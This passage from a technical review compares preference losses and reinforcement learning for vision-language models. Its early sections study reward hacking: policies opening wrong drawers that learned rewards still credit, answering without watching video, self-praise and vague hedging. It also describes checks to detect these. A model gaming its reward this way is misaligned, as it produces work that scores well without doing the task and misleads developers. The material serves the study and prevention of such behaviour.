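| Simulator's exact measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |
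| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer who tracked only success would have approved both unmodified learned rewards. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training with the exact reward.

Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. Given one random success and one random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The overall figure didn't reveal this weakness because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which Robometer recognised easily.

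The explanation comes from the KL-penalised objective that most of these methods share. If outcome $k$ has probability $p_k$ at first and always gets reward $R_k$, the best policy under the penalty gives it a new probability

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\, e^{R_k/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{R_j/\beta}}$$

Suppose that successes and wrong-drawer failures both get a reward of 0.6, other failures get 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.4. Starting from roughly the rates above (17%, 14% and 69%), successes rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%, while other failures fall to 45%. A bad outcome can therefore spread without outscoring success, as long as it scores well above the outcomes it can replace.

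Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a second task, in which the robot stacks a particular cube. They predicted that training with Robometer would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements of the cubes. The rate of wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

Their fix, shown in the last row of the table, is to re-render the frames with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. This is easy in a simulator, but there is no equally simple way to remove the credit for a mistake in a caption or a reasoning trace.

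### Checks before and during training

The drawer experiment suggests a check to run before training. A developer can sample responses from the initial policy, sort them by type of success or failure, and compare the average reward of each type. Any failure that scores well above the responses it could replace is likely to become more common. Luo and colleagues' predictions held in all nine studies where they applied this check. The developer still has to think of the right categories, and the policy may later produce a type of failure that it never produced at the start.

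During training, separate counts of different failures are more informative than one overall score. *ClaimDiff-RL* tracks invented details and missing facts separately on 160 images with human-written captions, which exposed the omissions that an overall score encouraged. Counting vague wording also helps, because a policy can avoid definite errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B". *ClaimDiff-RL* lowers the reward when the number of such phrases exceeds a limit that depends on the caption's length.

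Response length is very easy to monitor. It rose when Shen and colleagues' policy drew extra bounding boxes, and fell when Xing and colleagues' captions shrank to a single word. A sudden change is a good reason to read some responses, though it doesn't prove hacking, since useful reasoning can also get longer.

The KL divergence from the initial policy is less informative. In the drawer experiments, it ended up about the same for policies that had learned to open the wrong drawer as for those that hadn't.

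For vision-language models, developers also need to know whether the policy still uses the image. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes guessing from language as a primary form of multimodal reward hacking. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tests for a related problem in video by shuffling the frames and counting how many answers stay the same. The policy was Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with a reward for correct answers and format.

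The share of unchanged answers stayed between 75% and 78% until about step 16, then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Some unchanged answers are legitimate, because one frame can be enough to identify the colour of a car, so the sudden rise is a better warning sign than the level.

Xu also used the test as a penalty, subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward when a correct answer stayed the same after shuffling. With $\lambda = 1$, the share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the rise, but was between 78% and 88% when it started afterwards. This strongly supports running such checks from the beginning.

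However, the penalty can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. A correct, well-formatted answer normally gets 1, and a wrong one gets 0.1 for its format. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that is still correct after the shuffle gets 0. Accuracy was 61% when the penalty applied throughout training and 82% without it. Xu attributes the lower accuracy to the loss of answers that didn't depend on the video, but the reward may also have trained the policy to give some wrong answers. The shuffle test seems safer for monitoring than as part of the reward.

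Reading responses can reveal tricks that no existing measure covers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this with a language model that reads three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. It dates the start of hacking to the earliest step where suspected hacking is supported by evidence from later steps. If a trick appears in 10% of responses from halfway through training, the 24 responses sampled after that point have about a 92% chance of including it. For a trick that appears in 1% of responses, the chance is 21%, so a rare exploit can go unnoticed until it becomes common during training.

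## Preference losses compared with reinforcement learning

A policy learns a trick such as self-praise by producing it during training and getting a reward for it. Preference losses such as DPO make it possible to train a policy entirely on responses collected beforehand, in which case it can't learn new tricks by generating responses and having them scored.

### The DPO loss

For an image and question $q$ with a better response $y^+$ and a worse response $y^-$, the DPO loss is

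$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid q)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)$ is its probability under the frozen reference model. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely the response has become. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the response's implicit reward. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two implicit rewards into a probability that $y^+$ is the better response.

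This is the Bradley–Terry loss for scalar reward models, with the policy's own log ratio in place of the reward model's score. The substitution comes from the formula in the drawer experiments for the best policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$R(q, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q)$$

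where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $Z(q)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(q)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But both responses in a pair answer the same question, so the term cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other. DPO can therefore skip the reward model and train the policy whose implicit rewards best explain the labels.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, the modelled probability that the better response is preferred is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the policy's probability of producing the better response and halves that of the worse one, the implicit rewards become +0.35 and −0.35. The modelled preference probability rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

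The loss depends only on the difference, so it is also 0.41 if the better response becomes half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. In that case, the policy has moved probability away from both responses and towards others that nobody has judged.

### Making the pairs with a rule

The preference pairs for DPO can come from a rule as well as from human judgments. In the car-park example, two of the eight responses give the right count and six don't. Pairing each correct response with each wrong one yields $2 \times 6 = 12$ pairs. A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong yields no pairs, so DPO, like GRPO, gets no training signal from it.

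The first DPO and GRPO updates point in much the same direction. Each correct response is the better one in six pairs, and each wrong response is the worse one in two, so the first DPO update pushes a correct response three times as hard as a wrong one. GRPO's advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 have the same ratio, though the updates aren't identical because GRPO also averages over each response's tokens. The methods diverge later, when GRPO samples new responses and DPO keeps using the old ones.

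Comparisons of "DPO against rule-based reinforcement learning" often mix up two choices: where the feedback comes from, and whether training uses stored responses or fresh samples. Any combination is possible:

| Source of feedback | Stored responses | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | DPO on right and wrong answers | GRPO with an answer check |
| Person or model | DPO on preference labels | PPO or GRPO with a reward model |

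Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but collects new preference pairs from the policy during training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open multimodal model, tunes online and offline DPO separately and compares ways of combining them.

### Mixed Preference Optimization

Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL models use a preference loss for reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that DPO alone could produce repetitive responses and poor reasoning traces when they trained on a large dataset. They introduced Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which adds two terms:

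$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}}$$

The weights $w$ set the balance. The quality loss judges each response separately. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the implicit rewards, it equals

$$-\log\sigma(r^+ - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - r^-)$$

where $\delta$ is a moving average of recent rewards. With $\delta = 0$, the quality loss is 1.07 when the better response doubles in probability and the worse one halves, and 1.18 when both become less likely as in the earlier example. It therefore distinguishes two cases that DPO treats as equal. But $\delta$ follows the average reward down if all responses become less likely, so this protection is limited. The generation loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the better response, averaged over its tokens, and directly keeps that response likely.

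The training set has about 3 million pairs. For 2.5 million of them, a rule compared the final answer with a reference, and responses without a clear answer counted as wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues left general image questions out of this part because a rule would reject too many correct answers that used a synonym or a full sentence.

The other 750,000 pairs come from questions without a clear reference answer. The model first answers with the image. The team then cuts the response in half and has the model finish it without the image. They treat the original as the better response because the half written without the image is likely to contain more invented details. This method needs neither a judge nor a person, though the original may also contain errors.

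The table compares MPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same better responses. InternVL2-8B reasoned before answering in all three rows. M3CoT covers reasoning in several subjects, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image.

| Training | M3CoT | MathVista | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 56.8 | 82.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.8 | 64.2 | 84.0 |
| MPO | 79.2 | 67.0 | 88.1 |

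On MathVista, supervised fine-tuning produced 7.4 points of MPO's 10.2-point gain, so most of the gain came from imitating good responses. The worse responses contributed more on M3CoT, but the preference data included questions from that dataset, so its scores are weaker evidence of performance on unfamiliar problems.

Almost all of the ten preference losses compared on M3CoT beat supervised fine-tuning, but DPO and its variants gained little or nothing from reasoning before the answer until a generation loss was added.

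### InternVL3.5's two-stage recipe

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, first used MPO on about 200,000 stored pairs, then GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), an online relative of GRPO, on about 70,000 questions. GSPO computes advantages as GRPO does, but clips one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token. The team applied no KL penalty.

The team also used the stored responses to help select questions for the online stage. It kept questions that 20% to 80% of the responses answered correctly, which reduces the number of tied groups, and added questions from newer datasets.

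Their ablation on the 8-billion-parameter model is the most direct comparison of cost and accuracy. The last column averages seven reasoning benchmarks.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPU-hours | MathVista | MathVision | WeMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.2 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| MPO | about 300 | 75.9 | 52.6 | 47.7 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one pass | about 5,500 | 77.9 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 57.3 |
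| GSPO, two passes | about 11,000 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | about 5,800 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 60.3 |

MPO took 300 hours, about 5% of the compute for one pass of GSPO, and produced 73% of the gain. The 300 hours probably don't include generating the preference pairs, which came from an existing dataset. A developer who had to sample and check all the responses first would save less compute.

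Combining the stages worked better than running GSPO for longer. A second pass of GSPO took another 5,500 GPU-hours and added 0.9 points, whereas putting MPO before a single pass took only 300 more and added 3.0. The combined gain of 6.7 points is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains (2.7 for MPO and 3.7 for GSPO), so the model seems to learn mostly different things from the two stages.

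Wang, Gao and colleagues explain that MPO gives the online stage a stronger starting policy, which produces better samples and trains more stably. Alternatively, the MPO stage may simply have added more data, since the second pass of GSPO repeated questions from the first. Training on the same questions in both stages would distinguish these explanations.

Across the eight model sizes with results for each stage, from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, MPO raised the average score by 1.7 to 3.7 points, and GSPO, the online stage, then added 2.9 to 9.6. GSPO contributed more than MPO at every size except 30 billion. It also used much more compute, so these results don't show that it would add more than MPO with equal compute.

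### Pairs chosen with rubrics

Before the Huawei team behind RLR³ applied rubrics to GRPO, they used them to choose pairs for DPO. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, call this method rDPO. For each question, the policy writes 32 responses. A judge scores every response three times against a rubric, and the code keeps the median score for each criterion. It then selects pairs by these rules:

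- The better response must get full credit on all essential criteria, except that one may have partial credit.
- The worse response must fail an essential criterion or get only partial credit on at least two.
- Their weighted totals must differ by a minimum margin, which was 5 in the team's ablations.
- Each question supplies at most four pairs, chosen for the largest margins, and each response can appear at most twice.

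In the departure-board example, the criteria had weights of 3, 3 and 2, so a perfect response scores 8. A response whose only error is the delay scores 5, which is too close to 8 to form a pair at that margin. A response that also misquotes the notice scores 2 and can serve as the worse response.

Yu, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on questions about science diagrams (AI2D), charts (ChartQA) and several school subjects (M3CoT). For comparison, they made another set of preference pairs from outcomes alone.

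| Pairs | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Chosen by outcome | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Chosen by rubric | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

The policy generated the responses in both sets, so the 5.3-point loss from outcome pairs can't be explained by data from an older or different model. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions may have contributed, but the largest drop was on ChartQA, where guesses are rarely correct. The rubric rules also select pairs with a large difference in quality, which may matter as much as the criteria.

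This result is hard to reconcile with the success of right-or-wrong pairs in MPO, although the runs here had no generation loss to keep the better responses likely and started from a much stronger model. An answer check can still be a useful source of feedback. In the RLR³ experiments, GRPO with an answer-only reward raised the average score of a model of the same family and size by 2.9 to 3.9 points, although the data and tests were different.

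A larger experiment covered many tasks and also trained the policy to be concise. The original model scored 59.48 on the team's internal benchmark. Prompting it to be concise lowered the score to 52.36, while the model trained with rDPO scored 61.01 with the same instruction. The abstract reports the 8.65-point gain over the prompted model, but the gain over the original model is 1.53 points.

That gain depended on updating the reference model. The team split the pairs into three parts and used the latest policy as the new reference for each. With a single fixed reference, the score was 59.27, slightly below the original model's. Wang, Chen and colleagues had found that updating the reference every few steps harmed reasoning, so occasional updates may be safer than frequent ones.

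Removing the distinction between essential and additional criteria lowered the score to 58.36. Choosing pairs with the smallest acceptable margin instead of the largest gave 59.96, and choosing at random gave 60.76. Random choice did almost as well as choosing the largest margins, so requiring a minimum margin probably matters more than maximising the margin.

### Preference losses and online training on the same model

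Two other papers train vision-language models with both DPO and GRPO. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) generates visual questions and long reasoning traces. Its best models all start with supervised fine-tuning on 750,000 examples, followed by DPO on 129,000 examples in one version and GRPO on 70,000 in another. *Structured and Abstractive Reasoning on Multi-modal Relational Knowledge Images* (2025) uses the two methods as alternative second stages of training, on images that show entities and their relations.

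| Experiment | Preference loss | Online training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InternVL3.5*, one pass of GSPO | 56.3 (MPO) | 57.3 | +1.0 |
| *Long Grounded Thoughts* | 74.0 (DPO) | 75.7 | +1.7 |
| *Structured and Abstractive Reasoning* | 68.8 (DPO) | 69.9 | +1.1 |

Online training scored higher in every case, but only by 1 to 2 points, and no experiment matched both the data and the compute. The average also hides differences between tasks. On the relational images, GRPO led by 8.8 points on one task and trailed by 2.9 on another.

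*Long Grounded Thoughts* also found that online training from the original model, without the supervised stage, did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. A developer who skips supervised fine-tuning may therefore gain little from the extra compute or fresh samples of online training.

In a text-only experiment, *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to interpret searches for games. Ordinary DPO raised a combined reward from 0.836 to 0.843. A version that chose its pairs by comparing rewards within each group reached 0.861, so better pair selection improved the reward more than ordinary DPO had.

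GRPO became unstable with the combined reward, but with a single reward for search results, it scored higher on that reward than the group-based DPO. The paper suggests that a fixed, varied pool of responses makes several goals easier to balance but limits how far the policy can improve.

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compares preference losses and reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in separate experiments. With 20,000 preference pairs, DPO averaged 61.0 and MPO 61.5 over 16 benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for supervised fine-tuning on the better response in each pair. With a different model and different data, GRPO averaged 65.9 and supervised fine-tuning 62.8. The two supervised baselines aren't comparable, so GRPO's larger margin doesn't show that it is the better method.

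Their results do suggest that DPO can improve perception as well as style. On one of the models, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 4.2 points on text and chart questions, and GRPO's lead on such questions was 4.3. The vision encoder from a DPO-trained model also classified photographs better when detached from the language model (50.5% against 48.5%). DPO had an advantage in these comparisons, though, because its training used both responses in each pair and supervised fine-tuning used only one. When the team kept only pairs whose better response had fewer than 30 words, DPO's average lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.8.

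### The comparison in MM-Eureka

The evaluation tables in *MM-Eureka* seem to show a much bigger advantage for rule-based reinforcement learning. Meng and colleagues compared their models with InternVL2.5 models trained with MPO:

| Model | MathVista | MathVerse | WeMath | MMK12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 64.4 | 39.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| After MPO | 68.9 | 35.5 | 53.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.2 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 53.6 |
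| After rule-based reinforcement learning | 73.0 | 50.3 | 66.1 | 64.5 |

On MathVista, the gains were nearly equal (4.5 and 4.8 points). On MMK12, a test of school subjects, MPO lowered the score by 11.1 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 10.9. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model also lost 9.7 points on MMK12 after MPO, so the drop isn't limited to one model.

But the base models and training data differ, and MMK12 is Meng and colleagues' own benchmark. They built its test questions in much the same way as their training set, from the same kinds of school material, so their policy had trained on similar problems, at least in mathematics. The MPO models had trained on a broader mixture.

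The MPO scores also look suspicious. The 8B model got 26.6% in mathematics and 25.0% in physics, about what random guessing would give with four options. A model that improves on MathVista is unlikely to have lost nearly all its ability in these subjects. It may have failed to follow the required answer format, or the scoring code may have failed to find its answers. Reading a sample of its responses would help distinguish a reasoning failure from a formatting one.

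These figures can't show which method is better. The *InternVL3.5* ablation is more informative because both methods start from the same model. It found a gap of 1 point between them after one pass.

### Cost, hallucination and style

Preference losses take less compute mainly because they separate sampling and scoring from training. With fixed pairs, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything between updates. The scorer can also be slow. rDPO judges 32 responses per question three times each, and repeating those 96 judgements throughout an online run would take a lot of compute. Separate stages are also easier to schedule, since they don't need sampling, scoring and training hardware at the same time.

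Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, describe DPO as simpler and generally more stable than reinforcement learning, with benchmark results that are often as good or better. The compute figures for *InternVL3.5* support the claim that DPO is simpler. The comparisons on reasoning don't support the claim about benchmark results, but the gaps are small enough that a developer with little compute might reasonably choose DPO.

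Training on stored pairs with DPO avoids the sudden collapses that Meng and colleagues saw in their 32B model, but it can still lower accuracy, as it did with the outcome pairs, or lead the model to produce repetitive text.

Preference losses show their clearest gains in reducing hallucination. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on pairs of responses. The better response came from an existing dataset, and the model had finished the worse one without the image. The share of responses with invented objects fell from 18.4% to 7.6% on Object HalBench, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 40.6% to 31.3%. A method that checks individual claims gave similar results (7.3% and 32.3%), but in a separate comparison it used 992.7 tokens per pair, against 571.2 for finishing responses without the image.

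Song and colleagues found that DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning varies by test. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% on HallusionBench with DPO and 40.8% with supervised fine-tuning. On POPE, the F1 scores were almost equal, at 86.6 and 86.5.

Paired training is well suited to reducing hallucination because two responses can be nearly identical except for the invented detail, so the policy learns what to avoid. It also suits style, since judging which of two answers is more concise is easier than writing a rule for the right length. In the rDPO experiment, training made answers concise with much less loss of accuracy than prompting did.

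The benefits are uneven across other tasks. In *Flash-VL 2B* (2025), DPO raised one version's score on OCRBench from 696 to 764 out of 1,000, and its score on MMVet, a test of mixed visual skills, from 40.4 to 47.3. DPO also improved another version's scores on both tests, but lowered its scores on MMStar by 0.9 points and MathVista by 0.5.

### What stored pairs leave out

A preference pair records which response is better but not by how much. The four boxes from the detection example, with IoUs of 0.95, 0.82, 0.60 and 0, form six pairs. If DPO uses all six, its first update pushes the four responses in the proportions +3, +1, −1 and −3. GRPO with the raw IoU gives the rough box (IoU 0.60) an advantage of +0.02 and the miss (IoU 0) −1.63, which reflects how much worse the miss is. A minimum margin can remove trivial pairs, but the remaining pairs still count equally in the first update.

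Stored responses also become outdated as the policy changes. For example, a policy might learn from the stored pairs to stop counting vans as cars, then begin to miss cars partly hidden behind trees. The stored pairs may not contain this new mistake, whereas GRPO would sample it and penalise it. DPO also can't reinforce a good solution that never appeared in the stored responses.

Using responses from another model makes the mismatch worse. Yu, Hong and colleagues trained their Qwen model on pairs collected for InternVL, and it learned slowly with ordinary DPO. Training had the lowest final loss and the model ranked the most pairs correctly when they first used supervised fine-tuning on the better responses, so that the reference model resembled the data. These results measure how well the policy fitted the pairs and don't show that it answered new questions better.

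*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports another objection, that DPO is poorly suited to multi-step reasoning because it doesn't identify which steps deserve credit. GRPO with an answer check has the same limitation, since it gives every token in a response the same advantage. GRPO's fresh samples help somewhat, because a bad step that often leads to wrong answers will keep appearing in low-scoring responses, while a stored set of preference pairs may contain only a few examples of it.

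*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which focuses on offline training, cites several studies suggesting that fresh samples often produce better results in preference learning. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) compared Qwen models trained on stored pairs, on online data and on both. The combination gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks with Qwen2-VL-7B and on 6 of 10 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
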